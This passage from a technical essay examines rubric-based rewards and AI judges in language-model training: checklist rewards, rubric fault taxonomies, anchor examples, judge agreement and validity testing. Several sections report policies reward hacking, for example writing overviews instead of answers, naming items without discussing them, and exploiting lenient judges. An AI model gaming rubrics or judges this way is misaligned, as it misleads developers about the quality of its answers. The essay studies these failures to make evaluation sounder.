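Both rewards drew on the same reference answers, so the 4.2 points may come from making the requirements explicit. But the model that wrote the criteria may also have added knowledge of its own, and HealthBench scores answers against written criteria, which favours policies trained on such criteria. Criteria from a model without a reference answer gave 32.0%, while physicians' criteria gave 34.8%. Knowing what a good answer contains therefore seems to matter more than whether a person or a model writes the criteria.

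Gunjal and colleagues also removed the penalty criteria from the model-written rubrics, and the score stayed at 37.2%. This is weak evidence about a penalty like the one for false enthusiasm. They instructed the rubric-writing model to start each penalty with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", so many penalties were for leaving something out, which the ordinary criteria already discourage.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tests specific criteria on everyday requests. For each of 130,000 requests, a large model used several answers of varying quality to list the ways an answer could fail, then wrote weighted yes-or-no questions from the list. An AI judge scored two new answers on each question from 0 to 100, and a program checked anything countable, such as how often a letter appears. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer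 the higher-scoring answer. For comparison, they trained the same model on four other rewards, three of which appear in the table. The "four fixed criteria" are instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty, and Skywork is a conventional reward model.

| Source of reward | IFEval | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
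| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 | 37.1 |
| Four fixed criteria | 74.6 | 80.0 | 52.8 | 33.7 | 38.7 |
| One overall AI rating | 75.2 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 | 41.5 |

The checklists did best on IFEval and InFoBench, which test whether a model follows explicit instructions. The case for them is weaker on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which use general requests. On AlpacaEval, the checklists beat the four fixed criteria before the correction for length but trailed them by 1.6 points after it. On Arena-Hard, correcting for length and formatting cut the checklists' lead over the fixed criteria from 1.8 points to 0.5. Skywork, which applies no written criteria, beat the checklists on both general benchmarks. Specific criteria clearly helped the model do what users explicitly asked for, but these results give little reason to think they improved its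 answers in ways users hadn't spelled out.

The checklists also needed a vague criterion. In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers suspected reward hacking and added one requirement to every checklist, at the maximum weight. Under this requirement, a response must address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and in a tone that suits the context. "Excessive" and "suits the context" have no clear boundary. The published method therefore combines many narrow criteria with a broad one, and nobody has reported how well the narrow ones work alone.

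### Precise criteria about the wrong things

A clear criterion can still concern something that hardly matters. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers, many chosen because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Annotators wrote a short list of yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the two answers. AI judges then picked the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human rubric.

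Gemini 3 Pro was right 57.3% of the time with no rubric, 60.4% with its own rubric and 82.5% with the human rubric. Across seven judges, accuracy was 22 to 28 points higher with the human rubrics than with the judges' own. With only two human criteria, Gemini 3 Flash was right 75.4% of the time, compared with 58.0% using its own complete rubric.

More precise wording doesn't explain this gap, because the machine-written criteria were if anything stricter. Zhang and colleagues rated a sample and found 12.8% of the machine criteria extremely rigid, compared with 7.7% of the human ones. They also found more of the machine criteria unnecessary. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria they produced matched no human criterion.

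In one example, a user writes "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The machine rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% and calculates correctly scores higher than one that asks. More precise wording of the arithmetic check would not fix this, because the machine rubric has no criterion for asking about the missing rate.

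The pairs were selected to mislead judges, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs. Zhang and colleagues also didn't train a policy. However, *C2* (2026) supports their general point: it found that poor rubrics actively mislead reward models. It trained the reward model to assess a rubric first and follow it only if it seems helpful, which raised accuracy by up to 6.5 points on RM-Bench, a test of reward models.

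### Can a rubric's text reveal the fault?

Aich and colleagues offer a way to inspect a rubric before anyone uses it. Their taxonomy, RIFT, lists nine faults:

- Subjective language: a word such as "engaging" appears without any explanation of what counts.
- Ungrounded verification: the judge must check a fact but has no answer, source or procedure to check it against.
- Non-atomic criteria: one criterion bundles several requirements with no rule for partial credit.
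- Missing criteria: nothing in the rubric covers something the prompt requires.
- Rigidity: the rubric demands more than the prompt does, such as an exact phrase.
- Redundancy: two criteria score the same thing.
- Hackability: an answer can earn top marks by inflating a count or repeating keywords.
- Misalignment: the rubric grades something the prompt didn't ask for.
- Miscalibrated weighting: minor requirements can make up for failing the main one.

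The criterion "The answer is well organised and engaging" is subjective, and it is non-atomic because it combines two requirements. Under RIFT's rules, a rubric can use subjective words if it defines them with a threshold, a checklist, examples or a decision rule, such as counting an explanation as clear "if it defines the term and gives one example".

One of the measures that Aich and colleagues use to detect faults is the content validity ratio, which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975. A panel of N experts votes on whether a criterion is essential. If n of them say yes,

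CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio is 1 if everyone says yes, 0 if half do and −1 if nobody does. If four of five experts consider it essential that the stages of the salt explanation come in order, the ratio is (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.6. If only one of the five considers "has at least three headings" essential, its ratio is (1 − 2.5)/2.5 = −0.6. A rubric with just these two criteria has an average ratio of 0.

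Aich and colleagues used 720 damaged rubrics to show how each fault affects such measures. They introduced eight of the faults, one at a time, into half the criteria of all 60 expert-written rubrics, producing 480 versions. They made the other 240 by damaging a quarter or three quarters of the criteria in 15 of the rubrics. They handled the ninth fault, miscalibrated weighting, separately. Their classifier named the type of damage in the 480 versions with 75.0% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

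Subjective language was hard to detect. It lowered the criteria's rated relevance only slightly, and the classifier mostly confused it with ungrounded verification. The content validity ratio fell sharply for only three faults: hackability (by 2.83 standard deviations), rigidity (2.04) and misalignment (1.85). Subjective language's absence from this list makes sense because the ratio measures whether a criterion's subject matters, and a panel can agree that a clear explanation is essential without agreeing on which explanations are clear. A high ratio is therefore no evidence that a criterion is precise.

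A vague criterion could still be useful after a rewrite. But replacing "well organised" with "has at least three headings" turns a subjective criterion into a hackable one, and hackability is the fault that changes the ratio most.

Rewording the criteria doesn't help when a rubric gives more weight to the less important ones. Ten of 48 expert-written rubrics did this, as judged by Aich and colleagues' simulated panel. Even in the average rubric, an answer could fail the essential criterion with the least weight and still keep 95% of the score.

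### More agreement among judges, but not with experts

Judges may disagree about vague criteria, which suggests that rewriting the disputed clauses could be an easy fix. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judges, three of them Claude models. They split each rubric into short clauses and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite up to half of them, starting with the most disputed. It could see the judges' reasons but not any human scores. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other clauses in the same way.

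On 320 news summaries, the rewrite raised agreement among judges from 0.577 to 0.646, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Rewriting the other clauses left agreement at 0.572, so the gain depended on which clauses the editor rewrote. But Han and Kim detected no change in how well the judges' average ranking of the summaries correlated with that of human experts. The correlation went from 0.501 to 0.494, a difference of −0.007 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021.

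The researchers had decided in advance to count a rise in agreement among judges only if it was at least 0.05 and its interval excluded zero. Neither of their other datasets showed such a rise. Agreement among judges fell by 0.012 on medical conversations and rose by 0.027 on chatbot dialogues, and agreement with people did not change significantly on either. The medical test was weak because the editor rewrote only 5 of 34 criteria, which affected 15% of the cases.

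According to Han and Kim, the editor can't tell which reading of a clause the human annotators had in mind. When it picks one, the judges may all adopt a reading that the annotators didn't share. They recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human scores or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

The result is weaker evidence against rewriting than it looks. By the pooling formula for essay readers, raising agreement between single judges from 0.577 to 0.646 raises the reliability of a five-judge average only from about 0.87 to 0.90. If the rewrite only removed random error, the correlation with experts should rise by a factor of √(0.90/0.87), from 0.501 to roughly 0.51. That increase is well inside the confidence interval, so the study could not have detected it. In addition, the experts had scored the summaries under the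 original guidelines, so a rewrite that defined "coherence" better might lower agreement with their scores.

Still, the study found no sign that the new wording brought the judges' standard closer to the experts'. If it had, agreement with people would have improved more after rewriting the disputed clauses than after rewriting the others. Agreement was instead slightly lower after rewriting the disputed clauses on all three datasets, though each difference could be due to chance.

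### Filtering, selecting and attacking criteria

Other methods differ mainly in the evidence they use to decide which criteria to change.

*CalibratedRubric* (2026) also relies on disagreement among judges but discards the disputed criteria instead of rewriting them. It gives each criterion the score

(α + number of agreements) / (α + β + number of comparisons)

where α and β represent a starting assumption that keeps a criterion from looking perfect after a handful of comparisons. With α and β both set to 1, for example, a criterion on which judges agreed in 8 of 10 comparisons scores 9/12, or 0.75. The method needs at least three judges.

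*PReMISE* (2026) uses human preferences to select criteria. A separate step rewrites criteria that a bad answer can exploit, with the aim of preserving agreement among judges.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, for finding seriously flawed answers that pass every criterion in a rubric before training begins. One language model writes such an answer, a second confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds. In one example, a criterion asks for a definition of convergence without specifying what convergence means, so a wrong definition passes until the revision states the meaning.

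The table compares the four methods. They used different data, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable.

| Method | Evidence used | Change to criteria | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Kim | Disagreement among judges | Rewrites the disputed ones | More agreement among judges, no detectable change with experts |
| *CalibratedRubric* | Disagreement among judges | Drops the disputed ones | Agreement with human labels rose from 0.604 to 0.743 |
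| *PReMISE* | Human preferences; answers that fool the judge | Selects some, rewrites others | Selection raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%; rewriting cut the rate of fooled judgements from 46.4% to 36.0% |
| RubricArmor, by Yang and colleagues | Bad answers that pass | Revises until they fail | Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 77.1% |

Dropping disputed criteria improved agreement with people, but rewriting them did not. Dropping them leaves an easier set, so agreement can rise even if no remaining criterion measures anything better than before. In the salt example, a filter like this might discard the criterion about a helpful comparison and keep the rule about the first two sentences. Part of the gain therefore comes from leaving out some of what the rubric was meant to measure, which is called construct underrepresentation. The filter also keeps any criterion on which judges share the same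 bias. On the test in the table, AI judges marked 56% to 63% of criteria as met, while people marked 47%, and filtering did not remove this difference.

The *PReMISE* result shows that a rubric can become harder to exploit without judges agreeing more. The rate of fooled judgements fell by ten points, but agreement among judges also fell slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519, so a developer who compared the rubrics on agreement alone would have rejected the one that was harder to exploit.

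Yang and colleagues' tests suggest that a repair needs a real bad answer to work from. When their attacking model only described possible defects, overall accuracy was just 1.6 points higher than with the unrepaired rubric. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 69.1%, perhaps because revisions aimed at imagined defects penalised valid answers. The full method's gain didn't depend on longer rubrics. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

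They then trained three small models on the repaired rubrics. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AlpacaEval are the most relevant to surface features. RubricArmor raised the model's win rate from 27.7% to 39.6%, and the best rival method raised it to 40.0%. With a correction for length, RubricArmor did better than the rival, raising the win rate from 28.9% to 33.6%, compared with 31.9%. The repaired rubrics therefore seem to have rewarded length less. But RubricArmor's gain still shrank from 11.9 points to 4.7 after the correction, so much of the apparent improvement came with longer answers. The repairs also added missing requirements in addition to clarifying loose ones, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

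### What precision costs

Narrow criteria can give good answers low scores. The sailor's story fails a rule about opening sentences even though the rule doesn't prohibit stories, and a policy trained on that rule would stop producing them. Zhang and colleagues concede that yes-or-no checks may not capture quality in creative writing.

Narrow criteria also leave things out, because a rubric's author can specify only what comes to mind, which is usually something an answer should contain. Mahmoud and colleagues found that criteria about what an answer should contain carry 76.1% of the weight even in HealthBench, which physicians wrote.

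A policy can also satisfy only the literal wording of a precise criterion. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, medical answers earned reward for naming an item without discussing it. The same tactic raised the reward on a writing rubric by only 1.3 points, a gain indistinguishable from zero. Medical and writing rubrics differ in many ways, but the comparison suggests that a token mention can satisfy a specific criterion more easily than a loose one.

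Precision may not last through training, either. The same researchers had a lenient judge and a stricter one check answers against about 8,000 physician criteria. Before training, the lenient judge passed answers that the stricter judge failed on 27.5% of the criteria. After ordinary training on the rubrics, the figure was 44% to 46%. The lenient judge comes from the same family as the training judge, so the policy may have learned to produce answers that judges in that family wrongly pass. Or training may have produced more borderline answers. Whether a criterion is vague depends on the answers being graded, so wording that cleanly separated the original model's passing and failing answers may not separate the trained policy's.

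These drawbacks favour a mixed rubric, like the one in the checklist experiments. It combines narrow criteria, penalties for features that a policy can easily add, and a broad criterion for what the other items omit. Surface features can still influence scores on the broad criterion, so the developer should have the strongest available judge apply it and have people read a sample of the answers that judge passes.

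## Do anchor examples help?

A developer who struggles to define "well organised" can usually still recognise a well-organised answer. Writing tests train raters with anchor papers, which are sample essays with official scores that show what each score means. A developer can similarly put scored answers in an AI judge's prompt. These anchors often bring the overall level of the judge's scores closer to that of human raters. They are less reliable at improving how the judge ranks answers, and ranking matters more in training.

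(The term has a second meaning in model training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), the "rubric anchors" are the rubrics themselves, not scored examples.)

### How examiners choose and use anchor papers

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils. According to NCES, the federal agency that runs it, staff collect 200 sample responses to each question and select anchor, practice and qualifying papers from them. A committee of educators, subject experts and curriculum specialists reviews the selection and uses it to refine the scoring guide, so the examples also help improve its wording.

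In the training described in NCES's *Training Packets* (2008), a trainer reads out the question and the description of each score level, then takes the raters through the anchor papers and the practice papers. For long answers and some short ones, raters must also pass a test. NCES's *Qualifying Sets* (2008) specifies two sets of 10 to 12 papers that cover the whole range of scores, sometimes with both a strong and a weak example of the same score. Raters must match the official score exactly on 90% of papers for a two-point scale, 80% for a three-point scale and 70% for longer scales. Those who fail may get more training, score on probation or leave the team. Florida had a similar test. According to the *Report on the Scoring of the FCAT Writing Assessment*, a panel of experts scored the qualifying essays in advance, and scoring supervisors had to match the panel's scores exactly on 75%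 of them.

Such a test can show that raters have learned to match the official scores, but not which features of a paper they base their scores on. Suppose a rater scores 12 papers on a three-point scale by length alone, and ten of those scores match the official ones. The rater gets 83% right and qualifies.

### The same rubric with different anchors

*The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment* (2009) compares scores from two groups of raters who used the same rubric. One group's anchors came from a single school grade and the other's from three grades. The two groups' scores differed in overall level and in how they ranked the pupils' writing. The researchers presumed that the anchors caused these differences, rather than one group being stricter than the other.

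In an earlier conference paper on the same question, *Operationalizing the Rubric*, Popp, Ryan and Thompson (2003) reached a similar conclusion using writing by 669 pupils in grades 3, 5 and 8. They describe the anchors as the rubric's operational definition. On this view, "well organised" means whatever the anchors show it to mean, and changing the anchors changes the construct that raters score.

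For training, the change in ranking is more serious than the change in level, because it alters which responses GRPO reinforces.

### What raters know and the rubric omits

Rao and Callison-Burch give a reason to expect anchors to help AI judges. They compared Jev with three language models and found that the judges often scored lower than people did. They suggest that the human raters followed conventions that the criteria didn't state.

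One dataset in the study contains essays by learners of English in American grades 8 to 12. Trained raters had scored the essays on a five-level scale, and the AI judges received the same level descriptions but not the training. For grammar, level 2 means "many" errors, level 3 "some" and level 4 "minimal". How many errors count as "some" depends on how many these students usually make, which the raters could learn in training. The four judges matched the human grammar score only 0.4% to 19.0% of the time, while the raters matched each other 50.4% of the time. The judges did much better on cohesion, matching the human score 35.8% to 44.6% of the time, compared with 45.3% agreement between raters. The cohesion descriptions name things a judge can look for, such as transitional words.

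Rao and Callison-Burch found another sign of unstated conventions when they compared two sets of chatbot replies. People had rated both sets on an identically worded criterion, "engaging". The judges scored one set about 0.7 to 1.0 levels too low, but the other at most 0.3 too low. Raising every score by one level would have increased exact agreement on the first set from at most 26.7% to at least 69.5%, but reduced it on the second. The raters seem to have judged each reply against the others in its set. Anchors from the same set could show a judge that standard, which the criterion's wording doesn't convey.

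This explanation is exploratory, because Rao and Callison-Burch inferred the conventions from the judges' errors and didn't test any examples. They propose testing them by adding sample essays for each level. The result for another classifier, Perplexity's Decider, doesn't fit the explanation. Decider received the same text without examples and matched the human score on 51.0% of the learner essays' trait scores, almost the same as the raters' 51.4%. Perplexity has disclosed nothing about Decider's training that explains this.

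The judges' low scores may also matter less in training than they seem to. Jev's ranking of the learner essays correlated with the raters' average at 0.481, and the two raters' rankings correlated with each other at 0.483. Jev therefore ranked the essays about as well as a single rater did, despite scoring them far too low. The low scores would cause trouble mainly if the reward depended on essays reaching a level that Jev almost never gave, such as level 4.

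### Adding scored examples to a judge's prompt

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested examples with two AI judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. On school essays, it compared three ways of scoring separate criteria: all in one call, each in its own call, and each in its own call with some added context and three scored example essays (one high-scoring, one medium and one low-scoring).

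The measure of agreement is Kendall's τ, which compares how a judge and people order each pair of essays. It is 1 if they always agree on the order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The table shows the results for an argumentative essay. Both columns for each judge use separate calls, so the differences between them come from the examples and the context together.

| Criterion | GPT-4o, without | GPT-4o, with | Llama, without | Llama, with |
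|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 0.474 | 0.552 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| Organisation | 0.497 | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.529 |
| Word choice | 0.452 | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.459 | 0.553 | 0.559 | 0.523 |
| Conventions | 0.362 | 0.472 | 0.491 | 0.487 |

Adding examples significantly raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on all 13 criteria across three essay tasks. Llama's agreement rose significantly on two criteria and fell on three. On the argumentative essay, Llama without examples agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o with examples, so the examples may have corrected a fault in GPT-4o that Llama didn't have.

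GPT-4o's agreement with human scores could have risen without it learning to tell the criteria apart. Each example was high, medium or low on all the criteria, so a judge could learn from it what a good essay looks like overall and apply that impression to every criterion. People's scores on different criteria usually correlate, so this alone could improve agreement on each one. It would also fit with another result, that GPT-4o's scores on the separate criteria became more consistent with its overall score for the same essay (τ rose from 0.756 to 0.839). For people, the figure was 0.591, though different people gave the two kinds of score. Huynh and colleagues interpret this increase as a consistent understanding of essay quality, but a stronger halo effect would produce the same increase.

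Huynh and colleagues also varied the number of examples when a judge gave each essay a single overall score. The original instructions for human raters contained 10 to 18 examples. Cutting these to three reduced GPT-4o's agreement with people from 0.437 to 0.387 on the argumentative task, but raised it from 0.629 to 0.644 on another. Only the first task's examples came with explanations of their scores, so the explanations may matter more than the number of examples, though the two rubrics also differed in other ways.

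Examples helped less when models judged instruction-following. People had scored five answers to each of 50 instructions, both overall and on yes-or-no questions written for each instruction. With three examples, agreement with people on the overall score rose from 0.536 to 0.585 for GPT-4o and from 0.470 to 0.578 for Llama, but neither rise was statistically significant. On the yes-or-no questions, agreement rose from 0.464 to 0.471 for GPT-4o and fell from 0.445 to 0.426 for Llama. Huynh and colleagues point out that the example essays answered the same task as the essays being scored, whereas the example answers here responded to other instructions and came with other questions.

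A rubric written for a single prompt has the same problem. Examples from other prompts may not help much, and providing three for each of the 12,500 medical prompts in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment would require 37,500 scored answers.

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tried a much cheaper version. They added one randomly chosen example to the prompt, with a score from the judge model, and asked GPT-5.4 to find the best of four answers. Accuracy was 71.7% without an example, 72.4% with a good one and 73.8% with a bad one. A good example from an unrelated category also gave 72.4%. When they averaged eight scores per answer, the bad example made almost no difference (81.7% against 81.5%). Adding one sentence about what to look for, such as valid reasoning in mathematics, raised accuracy by 3.0 points with one score per answer and by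 2.1 points with eight.

These examples seem to have mainly helped the judge use the scale more consistently, which averaging also does. The judge couldn't have learned a human convention from them, because no person had scored them.

### Matching the marks without ranking the work

Anchors can make a judge look much more accurate without improving its ranking of the work it marks. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark 55 scripts, each containing five short physics essays. The models marked them with no guidance, with the human markers' guidance, and with that guidance plus five scored scripts from across the range of human marks. The table gives the average mark and the spread across models. The last two columns compare the models'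 average mark for each script with the average of five human markers, except in the last row, which compares one human marker with another.

| Marking | Average mark | Standard deviation | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, no guidance | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Models, guidance | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Models, guidance and anchors | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 0.03 |
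| People | 66.3 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 0.05 |

With anchors, the models' average error was less than half the typical difference between two people's marks, but they still ranked the scripts in an order unrelated to the human ranking. The models had learned which marks were common but not which scripts deserved them. A rough calculation from the spread and reliability of the human marks suggests that giving every script the average mark would have produced an error of only about 2.3.

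This is a hard test for anchors, because the human markers hardly agreed on a ranking either. Examples can't convey a standard that the people who scored them don't share. The study still shows that a small average error is poor evidence that anchors have worked.

If the only problem is that a judge's scores are too high or too low overall, a developer can correct them afterward by calibration, which means using human scores to adjust the judge's scale. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to remove most of the error that calibration can remove. A developer can also use the same essays to detect when an update has made a judge stricter. Rescoring 20 of them caught four of five such shifts.

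*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, a method that combines calibration with a more explicit rubric. A language model first turns the rubric into a fixed checklist with "score anchors" and descriptions of the boundaries between levels. The judge works through the checklist and cites evidence from the text. A statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored texts then converts the results into a final score. With GPT-4o judging school essays, RULERS reached a weighted kappa of 0.71 with human scores, compared with 0.44 for asking directly for a score and 0.49 for the best of three other methods. However, RULERS was not the best method when a Llama model judged a set of summaries.

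The other methods in this comparison had no access to the 200 human scores. Hong and colleagues report that calibration alone doesn't explain the gains. But RULERS derives its "score anchors" from the rubric and uses the human-scored texts only for calibration, so the result isn't evidence that scored examples in the prompt help.

### When every good example is polished

The main danger is that anchor examples teach a judge to reward the surface features they were meant to keep out of the scores. If the top-scoring examples are all long and polished and the low-scoring ones are short and plain, nothing shows whether the high scores are for content, length or polish. The judge may then rely on polish more than it would have with no examples.

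A crossed set avoids this by varying quality and polish separately. The table shows a crossed set for the criterion "well organised", where the developer cares about the order of the ideas and not about layout. The answers explain why the sea is salty. For each example, the last column gives a wrong rule that would fit the other three.

| Example | Text | Score | Wrong rule it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
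| Good and plain | The three stages in order, in ordinary paragraphs | 5 | Good order counts only if the answer is polished |
| Good and polished | The same text with headings and a bulleted summary | 5 | Polish spoils a good answer |
| Poor and plain | The same sentences with the stages jumbled | 1 | A plain style makes up for bad order |
| Poor and polished | The jumbled text with headings and a bulleted summary | 1 | Polish makes up for bad order |

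An ordinary pair of anchors would include only the second and third rows. That pair is equally consistent with a judge that scores the order of ideas and one that counts headings.

Examiners who pick anchors from typical work will rarely find all four kinds. Long, poor essays were rare in Fleckenstein and colleagues' pool. At the same rate, a sample of 200 responses like NAEP's would contain only two or three. A developer will usually have to write the missing examples and check that adding polish hasn't also improved the content.

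None of the experiments described here used a crossed set. Huynh and colleagues chose essays that were good or bad in every respect, Yeadon and colleagues chose scripts by their marks, and Lail and Markham chose examples at random. The nearest evidence comes from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who retrained reward models on corrective pairs that resemble the first and fourth rows of the table. The retrained models overcorrected for lists, and adding good answers that contain lists might have prevented this. However, training a reward model on hundreds of pairs is very different from showing a judge four examples.

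A direct test would give the same judge the same criterion with either four crossed examples or four ordinary ones, then have it score new answers that differ only in polish. Both sets need the same number of examples because extra examples might help regardless of their content. If the crossed examples work, polish should raise scores less than it does with the ordinary ones, and the judge should still give jumbled explanations lower scores.

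Even a good set of anchors may need updating during training, because the policy may learn forms of polish that the set doesn't include. The developer can add poor answers with the new polish as low-scoring examples. The studies of anchor papers suggest that changing the anchors may change what the scores mean, so the developer should have the judge rescore earlier answers with the new set before treating a rise in reward as progress.

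## How can a rubric's validity be tested before and during training?

After rewording a criterion and adding anchor examples, a developer still doesn't know whether a higher score means a better-organised answer. Agreement between judges can't establish that, because judges may share a bias. Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) offers a more methodical approach, in which the developer writes down each inference that leads from a response to a decision, then looks for evidence on those most likely to fail. The table applies Kane's four kinds of inference to the criterion "well organised".

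| Inference | Claim | What could break it | Study that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The judge gave this answer the score that the criterion calls for | The judge reacts to bullets or overlooks jumbled steps | Matched pairs |
| Generalisation | Other judges would score it about the same, and so would this judge on other prompts | Quirks of one judge or one set of prompts | Generalisability study |
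| Extrapolation | The expected score reflects how well organised the answer is | A bias that all the judges share, or a missing part of the quality | Multitrait-multimethod matrix, or an outcome measured without the rubric |
| Decision | Training on the score will make answers better organised | Training changes the answers that the judge sees | Trial runs and monitoring |

Kane doesn't count a poorly defined interpretation as valid. By that standard, "well organised" fails before anyone collects data, so the developer first has to decide whether it covers layout or only the order of the ideas. The examples below assume it covers only the order.

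### From response to score

A matched pair is two versions of an answer that differ in only one respect. If the developer pads the answer without reordering its ideas, the judge's verdict should stay the same, but if the developer jumbles the steps, a pass should become a fail.

Chen and colleagues measure invariance and sensitivity separately. Invariance is the share of irrelevant edits that leave a judge's verdict unchanged, and sensitivity is the share of relevant edits that change it. A judge that passes everything has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while a judge that changes its verdict after any edit has the reverse. Both judges average 0.5 on the two measures, so the average doesn't show the difference between them. Chen and colleagues therefore compare judges' sensitivity only at the same level of invariance.

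Whether an edit is irrelevant depends on the criterion. Making an answer more formal shouldn't affect its score for accuracy, but it should affect its score for tone. Chen and colleagues had people decide which edits changed the correct verdict and required at least 75% agreement. They also used models from three families to write the edits, check them and judge the results, so that no model was tested against itself.

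Limiting the length of the better answers can introduce a new bias. RewardBench, a public test of reward models, was designed to control for length by using pairs in which the better answer was no longer than the worse one. Chen and colleagues found that always picking the shorter answer was right on 59.7% of these pairs. A fairer set would include both good and bad answers of every length.

The developer also needs enough pairs. Suppose the judge marks each answer as pass or fail, with and without padding. In 12% of all pairs the padding turns a fail into a pass, and in 4% it turns a pass into a fail, so the pass rate rises by 8 points. McNemar's test uses only the pairs whose verdict changed. If b pairs changed from fail to pass and c changed from pass to fail, the test calculates

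(b − c)² / (b + c)

and treats a result above 3.84 as significant at the 5% level. The number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting the shift comes from a 1987 formula by R. J. Connor, which Zarathu publishes with code:

n = [(1.96·√d + 0.84·√(d − δ²)) / δ]²

The share of pairs that change in either direction is d = 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16, and the shift is δ = 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08. The formula gives 194 pairs. A typical result would be 23 changes to a pass and 8 to a fail, which gives a test statistic of 15²/31, or about 7.3. With only 50 pairs, the developer would miss the shift about 70% of the time.

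Smaller shifts need many more pairs. If the changes were 10% and 6%, a shift of 4 points, the developer would need about 780 pairs. An inconsistent judge also makes a shift harder to detect. With changes of 20% and 12%, the shift is again 8 points, but detecting it takes about 390 pairs. Scoring some unedited answers twice shows how many of the changes are noise.

Even a shift of a few points in the pass rate is worth fixing if the policy can easily produce the feature that causes it, such as padding. The developer should also measure how much a real improvement, such as putting jumbled steps in order, raises the pass rate. If that improvement raises it by 10 points and padding raises it by 8, training will probably produce a lot of padding.

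When the correct verdicts are known, the developer can count a judge's errors directly. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* used short science answers that contained some checklist points and lacked others. In that test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong on only 4.72% of its verdicts, but nearly all its errors were giving credit for missing points. It credited 10.4% of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer would know which lines to rewrite first.

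### From one score to the expected score

A training reward often comes from one judge that reads an answer once. Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, estimates how far such a score depends on who happened to give it. It treats the score as a sum:

score = average + response + judge + criterion + their combinations + remaining error

Each part of a score has its own variance. A large judge variance means some judges are stricter than others. A large variance for the combination of response and judge means judges rank the responses differently. Prompts can be another part, since some get higher scores than others. To estimate the variances, several judges score the same responses on the same criteria, preferably more than once. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that if each judge scores each response only once, a judge's random error can't be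 separated from its particular reaction to a response.

These studies can be fairly small. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) used 30 writers, four tasks, two human raters and seven AI raters, and estimated the variances separately for the two kinds of rater.

Once the variances are known, the developer can calculate how reliable other designs would be. For GRPO, the useful variance is the variance between responses to the same prompt, and a judge's general strictness drops out. With n judges who each score every response m times, the reliability is

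G = V(response) / [V(response) + V(response × judge)/n + V(error)/(n·m)]

In the Brazilian essays that Sunkavalli studied, scores had a variance of 13,716 between essays on the same prompt. Judges' disagreement over particular essays added a variance of 3,471, and differences when the same judge rescored an essay added 1,877. One score from one judge therefore has a reliability of 0.72. Three scores from that judge raise it to 0.77, while one score from each of three judges raises it to 0.88 with the same number of calls.

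Pupils' essays probably differ from one another much more than 16 responses from one policy do. If the variance between responses were a tenth as large and the errors stayed the same, reliability would be 0.20 with one judge and 0.43 with three. A simulation in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* fixed the judge's error rate at 4.72% and found that a common reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers varied. A developer therefore needs to estimate reliability on groups of responses from the actual policy.

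Adding more judges is not always worth the cost. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the choice of judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score on a safety benchmark, while the wording of their instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design that cost 120 times as much reduced it by only another 5%.

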